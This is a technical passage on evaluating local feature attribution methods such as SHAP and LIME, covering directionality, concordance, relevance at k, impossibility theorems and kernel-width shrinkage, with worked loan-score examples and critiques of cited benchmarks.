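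How many people this affects depends on the coefficient. With a coefficient of 3, an error of 0.05 can flip the sign only for applicants within about 0.017 standard deviations of the mean, or roughly 1% of them if income follows a normal curve. With a coefficient of 0.1, it can flip the sign for anyone within half a standard deviation, or 38%. Rare yes/no features are especially sensitive to error. If 1% of applicants have been bankrupt, the other 99% are all 0.01 away from the mean, so their normalized values contain the SHAP error multiplied by 100.

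The division can also introduce errors, because the formula subtracts the mean of the training data while the SHAP value is relative to the mean of the background rows, which may be a small sample. Suppose the training mean of income is 0 and the background mean is 0.1. An applicant with an income of 0.05 gets a SHAP value of 3 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −0.15, and dividing by 0.05 gives −3 instead of 3. The sign is wrong for everyone whose income lies between the two means. Subtracting the background mean instead would avoid this.

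In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues found that normalizing improved directionality for some features and lowered it for others, and they used normalized values in all their later SHAP tests. But they derived the formula for linear models, and with a nonlinear model it can make the sign wrong more often. Suppose the score is the square of income, and income is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is then 1, so the SHAP value is income² − 1, and the slope is twice the income. An applicant with an income of 0.5 has a SHAP value of −0.75 and a normalized value of −1.5, although the slope there is +1. Across all applicants, the raw SHAP value has the same sign as the slope for 50% of them, and the normalized value for only 32%.

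### Models that are not linear

No other way of reading the SHAP value would work for every such model either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a large family of methods and models. They consider only M, and ask whether a user can tell from one feature's attribution if the model's output will rise or fall when that feature increases a little. If not, the attribution can't reliably give the sign in G either, however well M has learned G.

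The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, as SHAP values do. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. The model itself need not be linear. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one. LIME is not complete, so the theorems don't apply to it.

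An example with one feature shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose half the people in the background data have an income of −1 and the other half an income of 1, and our applicant has an income of 0.5. Consider two models:

Model A: score = 3 × income

Model B: score = 3 − 3 × |income|

Model A's score rises with income throughout, while Model B's rises until income reaches 0, then falls. Both models average 0 over the background data and give the applicant a score of 1.5. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of 1.5 in both cases, yet a higher income would increase the applicant's score under A and reduce it under B. Normalizing doesn't help, because 1.5 / 0.5 is 3 for both models.

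Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example. Under two conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour in a neighbourhood around the applicant, the class of possible models contains one that has both. The first condition is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the class includes functions that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which are piecewise linear, satisfy the second condition if they are reasonably large.

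The main theorem turns this into a limit on how accurately a user can judge from the attribution whether the model is rising or falling. For any rule the user applies, add its probability of being right on the rising model where it does worst to its probability of being right on the falling model where it does worst. The sum can't exceed 1, which a coin toss achieves (0.5 + 0.5). The example shows why. A and B produce the same attribution, so a rule that outputs "rising" with probability q is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q.

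The same argument applies to whether a model uses a feature at all. In the squared-income model, income has a SHAP value of 0 for an applicant with an income of 1, but the slope at that point is 2. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

### How far the impossibility result reaches

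A worst-case theorem does not show whether the bad cases are common. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a simple class of models, a × xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and n is at least 2. They state that at x = 1 the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, provided that the background average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1.

The printed condition is not quite sufficient. With n = 2, a background mean of 0 and an average square of 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. But if the background is the single point 0.8, the average square is 0.64. This also satisfies the condition, yet the signs differ only about 2% of the time. The stated range holds whenever the background mean is zero.

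They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained 10 neural networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the correct sign for a feature, they ran the network on 20 copies of the example, with the feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked which direction gave the higher average output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. The LIME in this test sampled close to the example and fitted slopes, so it resembled the ideal LIME rather than the package's default.

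These experiments are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. Bilodeau and colleagues decided whether the output would rise by checking whether the raw attribution exceeded a threshold. That rule would fail even if the networks were linear, because the sign of a raw SHAP value depends on whether the example lies above or below the mean. They note that every method recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly, but for SHAP this requires the division that their rule omits. The experiments do show that the usual reading of SHAP values fails on real networks, but not how much of that failure a better reading could prevent.

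The result also depends on how rich the class of models is. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the full class, where complexity means how well a set of models can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative about those with low slopes and little curvature.

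This last condition also corrects Bilodeau and colleagues' claim that gradients always succeed when the changes to a feature are small enough. The claim holds for one model at a time, or for a class of models whose curvature has a limit. Their proposition, however, fixes the size of the change before the model is chosen, and whatever that size, a steep enough parabola can have a gradient of zero at the applicant and still change a lot within that distance.

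*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributing predictions to groups of features, is more dismissive of the impossibility result. It calls the result unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear explanation to capture a model with many linear pieces, and contrasts the result with its own theorems about very simple functions. This seems to misread the result. The theorem needs a rich class of possible models, because the user doesn't know which one produced the attribution, but the model itself can be as simple as Model B, which has only two linear pieces.

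Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead, despite the further complaint in *Sum-of-Parts* that they offer no clear alternative. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of 10 pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. Finding the sign of a single change's effect takes far fewer runs. To learn whether a raise of a given size would increase an applicant's score, the bank can run its model once with the old income and once with the new one. The answer is exact for M, but it establishes nothing certain about G.

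### Scoring explanations by the effect of an edit

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to grade explanations that language models write about other models. On three tabular datasets, on diabetes, criminal reoffending and credit, an evaluating language model reads an explanation and derives five predictions from it, each naming a change to the person's features and the class that the explanation implies. The benchmark then runs the explained model on the changed input and counts a prediction as correct if the probability moves in the implied direction. Changes in probability smaller than 0.01 earn half credit, and a random explanation should score about 0.5.

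This avoids the problem with raw SHAP values, because an account of a contribution no longer needs to match the sign of a slope to be correct. The target is also M, not G, so a high score indicates faithfulness to the model rather than alignment with the data.

Yet a language model with no access to the model it was explaining had the best average score on the original models, 0.74. Kim and colleagues' own system, which tests its claims by running the model before it answers, scored 0.70. On familiar data, a language model can often guess a sign from general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes.

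To check this, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the models. Their system then scored 0.71. The language model without access dropped to 0.60 in their tables, though they report 0.68 in the text and the three scores in the detailed table average 0.63. In that detailed table, the language model's score on the reoffending data fell from 0.78 to 0.44, which is below chance.

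## Concordance and relevance: whether the ranking and the top features are right

Directionality follows one feature across many people, whereas concordance and relevance are scored one person at a time. Both compare all of a person's attributions with the marginal effects in G, and Wang and colleagues then average the scores over the test instances.

### The concordance formula

Rank the features by their marginal effects, rank them again by their attributions, and let d be the difference between a feature's two ranks. Concordance is the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings:

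concordance = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [D × (D² − 1)]

Here D is the number of features. Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. Because the formula squares the differences in rank, one feature that is four places out lowers the score as much as sixteen features that are each one place out.

For the loan applicant, the result depends on whether we rank the features by absolute size or by signed value, with the most positive number first.

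| Feature | Marginal effect | SHAP value | Ranks by size (effect, SHAP) | Ranks by signed value (effect, SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | −1.5 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Debt | −2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Credit history | 1 | 2.5 | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

When the features are ranked by size, the squared rank differences add up to 8 and concordance is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. When they are ranked by signed value, the squared differences add up to 14 and concordance is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The ideal LIME scores 1 under both rankings, while default LIME scores 0.4 by size and −0.8 by signed value.

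### Size or signed value

Wang and colleagues don't say plainly which ranking they used. They write of ordering the features by importance, which suggests ranking by magnitude. Their list of the loan features in order of importance also suggests this, because it puts two features with negative effects near the top and sex, which has no effect, at the bottom. But they specify magnitude only when they define relevance. In their worked example, an applicant called John, they illustrate the ranking with his largest positive and largest negative SHAP values, and use magnitudes only afterwards, to pick the top three features.

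The paper's results fit the signed ranking much better. In the loan simulation, raw SHAP had a mean concordance near 0, no better than the random explainer. Even exact SHAP values for a perfectly learned linear model would average exactly zero in a symmetric population, whatever the coefficients are. Every applicant in such a population has a mirror image with the opposite value on each feature, and therefore the opposite SHAP values. This reverses the signed ranking, so our applicant's concordance of −0.4 becomes 0.4 for the mirror image, and the two cancel in the average.

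Ranking features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring sign, gives a very different average. Suppose two features are independent and normally distributed, and one has r times the effect of the other per standard deviation. The stronger feature gets the larger SHAP value with probability (2/π) × arctan(r), which is 70% for r = 2 and 80% for r = 3. Combining all the pairs gives an average concordance of 0.78 for our loan score. The average would be 0.88 for the ten coefficients in Wang and colleagues' simulation if their features were independent and normal.

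Those features were neither, and the explainer ran on a neural network that had not learned G perfectly. But normalized SHAP values for the loan data scored about 0.6. Normalizing removes each person's distance from the mean, and that distance only adds noise to a ranking by size. If Wang and colleagues had ranked by size, the raw values should have scored somewhat below 0.6, not close to 0.

So the paper probably ranks features by signed value. If so, the near-zero concordance isn't separate evidence against SHAP, because it comes from the same sign flip below the mean that keeps directionality near one half. A signed ranking also tests a claim that few researchers would make, since it places debt below age even though debt has the second-largest effect on the score and age has none. The revised paper replaces concordance with strength alignment, which compares overall importances rather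 than one person's attributions.

### Ties, minor features and units

The formula is exact only when no two features share a rank. For the earlier model with equal coefficients for income and credit history, the ideal LIME coefficients are 2, −2, 2 and 0, so three features tie for first place by size. The usual remedy is to give each tied feature the average of the places they share, here 2, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. This gives 0.77, while putting the same averaged ranks into the formula gives 0.8. Software that breaks ties by column order could return anything from 0.2 to 1, depending on the order of the bank's columns.

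The true effects can also tie. For an experiment on 100 simulated datasets, Wang and colleagues drew whole-number coefficients between −10 and 10. There are only 21 possible values, so any dataset with more than 21 features must contain ties, and the printed formula does not account for them.

Concordance also gives every place in the ranking the same weight. In the ten-feature loan simulation, swapping credit score (coefficient 5) and income (3) lowers an explainer's concordance by 0.012. Swapping age (0.0005) and sex (0) lowers it by the same amount. An explainer that orders the three most important of ten features correctly and the other seven at random has an average concordance of only 0.66. If those seven effects are all close to zero, hardly any reader would care about the errors that lower the score by 0.34.

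Concordance depends on units, just as directionality does. If the bank records income in dollars, income's coefficient is tiny and ranks third by size instead of first. The applicant's concordance then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the SHAP values haven't changed.

Wang and colleagues avoid this in the loan simulation by standardizing the features. They also warn that average absolute SHAP values, which many papers use to rank features overall, can order features differently from their marginal effects unless all the features have the same distribution. Standardizing alone doesn't prevent the two orders from differing. Suppose 1% of applicants have been bankrupt, and bankruptcy has a standardized coefficient of −3. Its average absolute SHAP value is about 0.6, because nearly everyone is very close to the mean. A normally distributed feature with a coefficient of 1 averages 0.8 and ranks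 higher. Neither order is wrong, because bankruptcy has a very large effect on a few people and almost none on the rest.

### Concordance by chance

An explainer that orders the features at random has an average concordance of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(D − 1), which is 0.58 for four features, 0.33 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. With only four features, 11 of the 24 possible orders have a concordance of 0.2 or more, so we can't conclude much from a single applicant's concordance.

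Averaging over 100 applicants reduces the standard deviation for ten features to 0.033, but only if the errors for different applicants are independent. If M is nearly linear, an ideal LIME returns almost the same coefficients for everyone, so its 100 scores are effectively a single measurement. The error bar around their mean can then be tiny even if another model trained on similar data would have produced quite different scores.

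### Relevance at k

Relevance at k compares two shortlists, the k features with the largest marginal effects and the k with the largest attributions, both by absolute size:

relevance at k = (number of features on both lists) / k

The applicant's true order is income, debt, credit history, age. SHAP's order is credit history, debt, income, age. The top-k lists share no features at k = 1, only debt at k = 2, and all their features from k = 3, so the scores for k = 1 to 4 are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1. Default LIME gets the same four scores, and the ideal LIME gets 1 at every k.

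Wang and colleagues describe relevance as recall, the share of the truly important features that the explainer finds. Since the true list and the explainer's list both have k features, relevance is also precision, the share of the explainer's choices that are correct. The order within the lists doesn't affect the score, but the cut-off does. If the third and fourth largest effects are 1.01 and 1.00, an explainer that picks the fourth feature instead of the third has a relevance at 3 of at most 2/3.

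A score of 1 is less impressive when the list covers most of the features. The applicant has four features, so the score is always 1 at k = 4 and at least 2/3 at k = 3. A random explainer puts each feature on its list with probability k/D, so it scores k/D on average. Its average relevance at 3 is therefore 0.3 with 10 features and 0.03 with 100. With 10 features, it finds at least one of the top three with probability 0.71 and all three with probability 1/120.

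This makes raw relevance hard to compare across datasets of different sizes. Wang and colleagues' 100 simulated datasets have between 3 and 100 features. With 3 features, any explainer has a relevance at 3 of exactly 1, and the score of an uninformative explainer then falls steadily as features are added. One way to correct for this is:

corrected relevance = (relevance − k/D) / (1 − k/D)

With this correction, guessing averages 0 and a perfect list still scores 1. An average relevance at 3 of 0.4 becomes 0.14 with 10 features but 0.38 with 100, so the same raw score is much better evidence in the larger dataset. For the loan applicant, the corrected scores are −1/3, 0 and 1 for k = 1 to 3, and the score is undefined at k = 4, where the correction divides zero by zero. The 1 at k = 3 still shows little, because it only requires SHAP to give age the smallest number.

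### When the two scores disagree

The same explanation can score well on either concordance or relevance and badly on the other. These three rankings order ten features by size, and each gets the order wrong in a different way.

| Explainer's error | Concordance | Relevance at 1 | Relevance at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two most important features | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Orders the top three correctly and reverses the other seven | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
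| Swaps the top three with the next three | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Someone choosing three factors for a follow-up study would get exactly what they need from the explainer in the second row, even though it has the lowest concordance. The explainer in the third row would badly mislead them, although its concordance of 0.67 seems good. For a researcher who wants to report the complete ranking, the first explainer is clearly the best of the three.

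### Six scores for agreement between explanations

Similar scores existed before Wang and colleagues proposed theirs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction. Of these, 21 counted a difference in the top features, 19 a difference in signs, 18 a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 a difference in the order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. All but one said the values themselves were not directly comparable across methods.

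Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six scores, which use the size of an attribution only to rank the features. The table shows these scores for our applicant, comparing SHAP with the ideal LIME. Since the ideal LIME returns the true coefficients, these are also SHAP's scores against G. The first four scores use k = 3, and the last column gives the average score of a random explainer.

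| Score | What it measures | SHAP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both lists contain | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that both lists put in the same place | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that is on both lists with the same sign | 1/3 | 0.375 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with both the same place and the same sign | 0 | 0.125 |
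| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over a chosen set of features | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Feature agreement has the same formula as relevance at k, and rank correlation over all the features is concordance. The other four measures add information. Rank agreement checks the order within the shortlist, which relevance ignores. It is very strict, because an explainer that moves the third feature to the top also pushes the first two out of place and scores 0. Sign agreement also checks direction, but a low score can mean either wrong signs or different features in the lists, so it is best read alongside feature agreement. Signed rank agreement is the strictest of the six, because a feature counts only if both its place and its sign are right. In the example, it excludes debt only because its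 sign is wrong and credit history only because its place is wrong.

Pairwise rank agreement is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the probability that the explanation correctly ranks two randomly chosen features by importance. SHAP ranks three of the applicant's six pairs correctly, and all three include age.

Krishna and colleagues also tried less strict versions. Weighted rank agreement gives partial credit for a near miss, which raises the applicant's score from 1/3 to 5/9. Top-k rank correlation leaves out every feature that neither explanation puts in its top k, which avoids noise from minor features. With k = 3, this removes age and lowers the applicant's score from 0.2 to −1, because SHAP ranked the three features that matter in exactly the reverse order and only its correct placing of age had kept the concordance above zero.

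Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. When they explained a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features for each criminal defendant, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1, and the average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27 for LIME and 0.11 for Kernel SHAP. But on photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95.

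Some of these results should be read against the agreement expected by chance. Krishna and colleagues treat a feature agreement below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, but on COMPAS they used k = 5 with seven features, so two random explanations would agree on 0.71 on average. They also found more disagreement on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, and suggested that having more features makes two rankings less likely to match. Random rank agreement is 1/D, where D is the number of features, so we should expect some decline. They saw no drastic change across four datasets with 7 to 128 features when they used rank correlation and pairwise agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on D. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

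### From agreement to accuracy

Two explanations can agree and both be wrong. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) turned the six scores into a test of accuracy by replacing one of the explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression. It calls these coefficients the ground truth, but they belong to the trained model M rather than to G. The test therefore measures faithfulness to M, with the slope as the target.

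These are some of the results on HELOC (applications for home-equity credit), German Credit and a synthetic dataset:

| Dataset | Explainer | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, 23 features | Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| | SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.291 |
| | LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| German Credit, 60 features | Random | 0.129 | 0.014 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
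| | SHAP | 0.172 | 0.025 | 0.171 | −0.001 |
| | LIME | 0.971 | 0.837 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Synthetic, 20 features | Random | 0.155 | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.008 |
| | SHAP | 0.544 | 0.181 | 0.544 | 0.868 |
| | LIME | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.822 | 0.973 |

The random rows are essential for interpreting the scores. Agarwal and colleagues write that they average the top-k scores over every possible k, which would give a random explainer a feature agreement of about one half. The random explainer's reported values are far lower and match an average over only the top quarter of the features. For HELOC, that means k = 1 to 6 and an expected score of 0.152, close to the 0.149 in the table. SHAP's 0.195 is therefore slightly better than guessing, though a reader who trusted the description would think it much worse.

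The large gap between LIME and SHAP arises mostly because both are compared with the model's coefficients, which are slopes. Agarwal and colleagues turned off LIME's binning and made it sample close to each person, so it also estimated slopes, whereas SHAP estimates contributions. Plain gradients have a rank correlation of 1 on HELOC because the gradient of a logistic regression is its list of coefficients multiplied by a single positive number. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value turns it into a kind of contribution, and the rank correlation drops to 0.291, the same as SHAP's.

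Integrated Gradients also scores 1, but only because Agarwal and colleagues switched off its usual multiplication by the input. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zeros, it would have ranked the features in the same order as gradient times input. Changing one setting can therefore lower a method's score from perfect to poor, even if the method is just as accurate at what it measures.

SHAP's sign agreement is practically equal to its feature agreement, so when it picked a correct feature, it nearly always had the right sign. Exact SHAP values, by contrast, usually get a directionality of one half. The difference probably arises because SHAP compared each person with a row of zeros here, as its close match with gradient times input suggests. Agarwal and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 in the training data, so almost nobody has a value below zero.

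Rescaling by the range also changes what importance means. The coefficient becomes the effect of moving a feature from its lowest value in the data to its highest, so a single applicant with an extremely high income would be enough to push income up the true ranking.

### Local concordance in LEAF

The term "local concordance" has a different meaning in LEAF, a software framework that *To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced for evaluating LIME and SHAP. It compares two predictions rather than two rankings. Write f(x) for the model's output and g(x) for the output that the explanation implies when it keeps only K features. The score is then:

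local concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

In one example, a model gives someone a 0.72 probability of frequently consuming caffeine. SHAP's four largest contributions and the base value add up to 0.67, which gives a local concordance of about 0.95. LIME averages 0.78 on the same case. If the explanation keeps all the features, exact SHAP values always score 1, because they add up to the prediction.

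For our loan applicant, an explanation with all four SHAP values therefore has a local concordance of 1 and a concordance of 0.2. The LEAF score would not change if SHAP swapped the values for income and credit history, because the total would be the same. The score can show whether a shortened explanation still accounts for the prediction, but it gives no evidence about which features matter more in G.

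### Attributions that change while the ranking stays the same

Concordance and relevance use only ranks, so we can use them to compare SHAP with LIME even though the two methods' numbers are in different units. However, a change in a value's size affects these scores only if it alters the order. The applicant's SHAP value for credit history could rise from 2.5 to 25 without affecting either score at any k.

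Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a milder version of this in practice. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, froze it, and then replaced each person's age in the model's input with the midpoint of an age bin. The coarsest version used three bins of equal width, so the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with the original and the binned ages, and re-ran the explainers on the original ages with new random seeds to measure how much the attributions vary with the seed alone. Patel also switched off Kernel SHAP's default feature selection, because it can produce attributions of exactly zero, which would have created ties.

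With three equal-width bins, the median change in SHAP's attribution for age was 59 times as large as the change from a new seed. In the other five binning schemes, it was between 2.4 and 17 times as large. Yet the median overlap between the top three features before and after binning was 1.00 in all six schemes, and the median Spearman correlation was at least 0.979. With 12 features, moving one feature up or down by two places gives a correlation of 0.979.

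The factor of 59 is so large partly because Kernel SHAP's own noise was tiny. The median change was about 0.02 on the probability scale, or roughly 5% of the combined attributions for a prediction. Patel proved that, for Kernel SHAP, explaining the frozen forest with binned ages is exactly the same as explaining the original forest for a person with the rounded age against a background of people with rounded ages. The change was therefore a correct response to different inputs, although a top-3 score would not have shown it.

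LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its own noise in only two of the six binning schemes. The median correlation between its rankings from two runs on identical data was 0.944. Between the original and binned ages, where Patel used the same seed for both, it was at least 0.986. Someone comparing two single LIME runs therefore could not tell whether a change in the ranking came from the binning or the random seed.

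## SHAP and LIME on models whose coefficients are known

When the explainer runs on a readable model, such as a linear regression, any gap between an attribution and its target comes from the explainer or the choice of target, not from the training algorithm. For SHAP on a linear model, a short formula gives the exact answer. LIME takes more work to check because its coefficients come from a regression on random samples and depend on that regression's settings.

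### When LIME returns the coefficients

In the 2024 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues proved that LIME's coefficients approach a linear model's coefficients, β, as the number of samples grows. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model has no intercept, that the user has turned off binning, and that LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution centred on the applicant, with independent features that each have a variance of 1.

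The proof starts from the solution of the ridge regression. Put the samples in a matrix X with one row per sample, their weights on the diagonal of a matrix W, and the model's outputs in a vector y. With the default penalty of λ = 1, the solution is:

LIME coefficients = (XᵀWX + I)⁻¹ XᵀWy

The identity matrix I is the only trace of the penalty. Because the model is linear, y is just Xβ, so:

LIME coefficients = (XᵀWX + I)⁻¹ (XᵀWX) β

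Without I, the two matrices would cancel and leave β. Every diagonal entry of XᵀWX is a sum over the samples, so it grows as LIME draws more of them, while I stays the same size. With enough samples, I no longer matters. (The printed proof puts the penalty's 1 inside the sum over samples, which would add it once per sample and stop it from fading. It belongs outside the sum, and the conclusion is correct.)

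If the features are uncorrelated in the weighted samples, the formula splits into one equation per feature:

LIME coefficient of j = β of j × V / (V + 1)

Here V is the weighted sum of the squared values of feature j. Suppose two features have coefficients of 3 and 2, with V = 0.25 for the first and V = 9 for the second. The factors are 0.2 and 0.9, so LIME returns 0.6 and 1.8. Both signs are correct because the factor is never negative, but the ranking is reversed. This explanation would get the maximum score for directionality, a concordance of −1 and a relevance at 1 of 0.

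The penalty preserves the signs only because the features are uncorrelated. For example, coefficients of 3 and −1 can be written as 1 + 2 and 1 − 2. If the sampled features are strongly correlated, the penalty may multiply the shared 1 by 0.9 and the opposing 2 by 0.2. The coefficients become 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the second has the wrong sign. LIME mostly avoids this by sampling each feature separately, regardless of correlations in the real data.

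### Kernel width and number of samples

In practice V is rarely as small as 9. For an applicant who is average on every feature, we can work out roughly what it is under the theorem's assumptions. Wang and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−D²/2ν²), with width ν. With d features and N samples:

V ≈ N × [ν² / (1 + ν²)]^(d/2 + 1)

With ten features, 1,000 samples and the default kernel width of 0.75√10 ≈ 2.37, V is about 375 and the shrinkage is 0.3%. With a width of 1, V is about 16 and the shrinkage is 6%. With a width of 0.1, V is about one billionth, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients almost to zero. This agrees with the warning in Remark 1 of the paper that a very narrow kernel pushes every LIME coefficient towards zero.

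The remark that a narrow kernel makes the factors multiplying β small is correct, but the appendix's argument does not show it. The appendix derives an upper bound on the matrix that multiplies β and points out that this bound becomes very large when the kernel is narrow. The matrix itself can never stretch β, because its factors all have the form V / (V + 1) and stay below 1, and a narrow kernel brings them close to 0.

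The appendix simulations are more useful. Wang and colleagues generated ten random sample matrices for each combination of 5, 10 or 100 features and between 10 and 100,000 samples, and measured how far the multiplying matrix was from the identity. The distance fell roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot as the number of samples increased, and more slowly for narrow kernels. The formula predicts this, since 1 − V / (V + 1) is close to 1/V, and V is proportional to N.

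They then compared LIME's default settings with much larger ones, this time on a neural network trained on a version of the loan data with independent features. The network's AUC, which measures how well it separates approved from rejected applicants, was 0.99 out of 1. The default run used a width of 2.37 and 1,000 samples (the package's own default is 5,000), and the other run used a width of 10,000 and 10,000 samples. The larger settings significantly improved directionality for age, cosigner and sex, and raised the average concordance.

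Shrinkage was only about 0.3% to begin with, so it can't explain much of this improvement. Sampling noise is a more likely cause. Age and sex have almost no true effect, and under the 2024 formula such a feature passes only if its attribution is less than 1% of the applicant's largest one. A little noise is enough to push the attribution over that limit, and taking ten times as many samples reduces the noise by a factor of about three. But the comparison also widened the kernel, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

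A wider LIME kernel does no harm when the model is linear, and may help when the model is a bumpy approximation to a linear rule. With normally distributed samples, LIME's fitted slope is the model's slope averaged over the weighted samples. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the average is correct at any kernel width. If a network's output fluctuates around a straight line, averaging smooths out the fluctuations.

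For a curved model, averaging removes the very thing a local explanation is meant to show. Suppose the score is the square of income, the applicant's income is 1, and LIME draws its samples around the average applicant, as the package does by default. The true slope at this income is 2. Ignoring the penalty, LIME's slope is 2 / (1 + ν²):

| Kernel width | LIME's slope |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 |
| 0.75 (default for one feature) | 1.28 |
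| 2.37 (default for ten features) | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

At the widest setting, everyone gets a slope of 0, whatever their income. A user with ten features can't choose 0.1 instead, because the penalty would then shrink every slope toward 0. The advice to use a very wide kernel is therefore good when the true rule is linear, as it was in these simulations, but a researcher with real data usually doesn't know whether it is.

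### Variants with and without bins

The theorem doesn't cover LIME's default, which sorts features into bins. For the default, *Explaining the Explainer* derives the average coefficients for a linear model and finds that important features can vanish from the explanation when the user changes one parameter. It also proves that the fitted model's local error generally stays above a positive minimum. With one feature, for example, the fitted model's only input is whether a point is in the bin, so it can return only two values and can't match a sloping line, however many samples are used.

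Garreau and von Luxburg found that default LIME gives a coefficient near zero to features that a linear function doesn't use. They also found that it produces artefacts that can mislead when a model divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each, as decision trees do.

In 2021, Agarwal, Jabbari and others proposed C-LIME, a variant of LIME with no bins, sample weights or penalty. According to Wang and colleagues, its coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, and for a linear model they equal the model's own coefficients. When the model is curved, this gradient is an average over the sampled region, by the averaging argument above. Because of this result, Wang and colleagues turned off binning in all their LIME experiments, so their LIME scores are for a better-suited version than the one most users run.

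### Probabilities and log-odds

Many of the models that people explain are classifiers, and even a simple one like logistic regression isn't linear in its predicted probability. Logistic regression computes a linear score, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), and converts it into the probability p.

Suppose our loan score is the log-odds of approval, so the applicant's score of 3 means a probability of 95.3%. One more unit of income adds 3 to the score. For this applicant, that raises the probability to 99.8%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. For someone with a score of −1.5, it raises the probability from 18% to 82%, a gain of 64 points.

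On the probability scale, the effect of income depends on all the other features, so there is no fixed contribution to compare an explanation with. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed explaining the log-odds, which split into one term per feature. The LIME and SHAP packages both accept any output function, so this takes only a few lines of code.

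Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds affects the sizes of the attributions more than their signs. At any point, the slope of the probability with respect to a feature is that feature's coefficient times p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature. An unbinned LIME fitted to probabilities from normally distributed samples should therefore keep the signs and order of the coefficients. If the background is a single average applicant, SHAP values also keep their signs, because adding a feature moves the probability in the same direction as the log-odds, but their relative sizes change.

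### Forty datasets

Rahnama and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using 20 regression and 20 classification datasets from public repositories. They trained linear regression on the regression datasets, and logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes on the classification datasets. Gaussian naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class and fits a normal curve to each one, so its log-odds are also a sum of one term per feature. They explained each test instance with LIME and Kernel SHAP, using 5,000 samples, and gave both methods the log-odds for the two classifiers.

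For linear and logistic regression, the target for each feature was its coefficient times the person's value. For naive Bayes, it was the feature's term in the log-odds. They computed the Spearman correlation between the absolute values of the attributions and the targets, which is our concordance by size with a different target. They expected a good explainer's correlation to average above 0.7 and never fall below 0.5.

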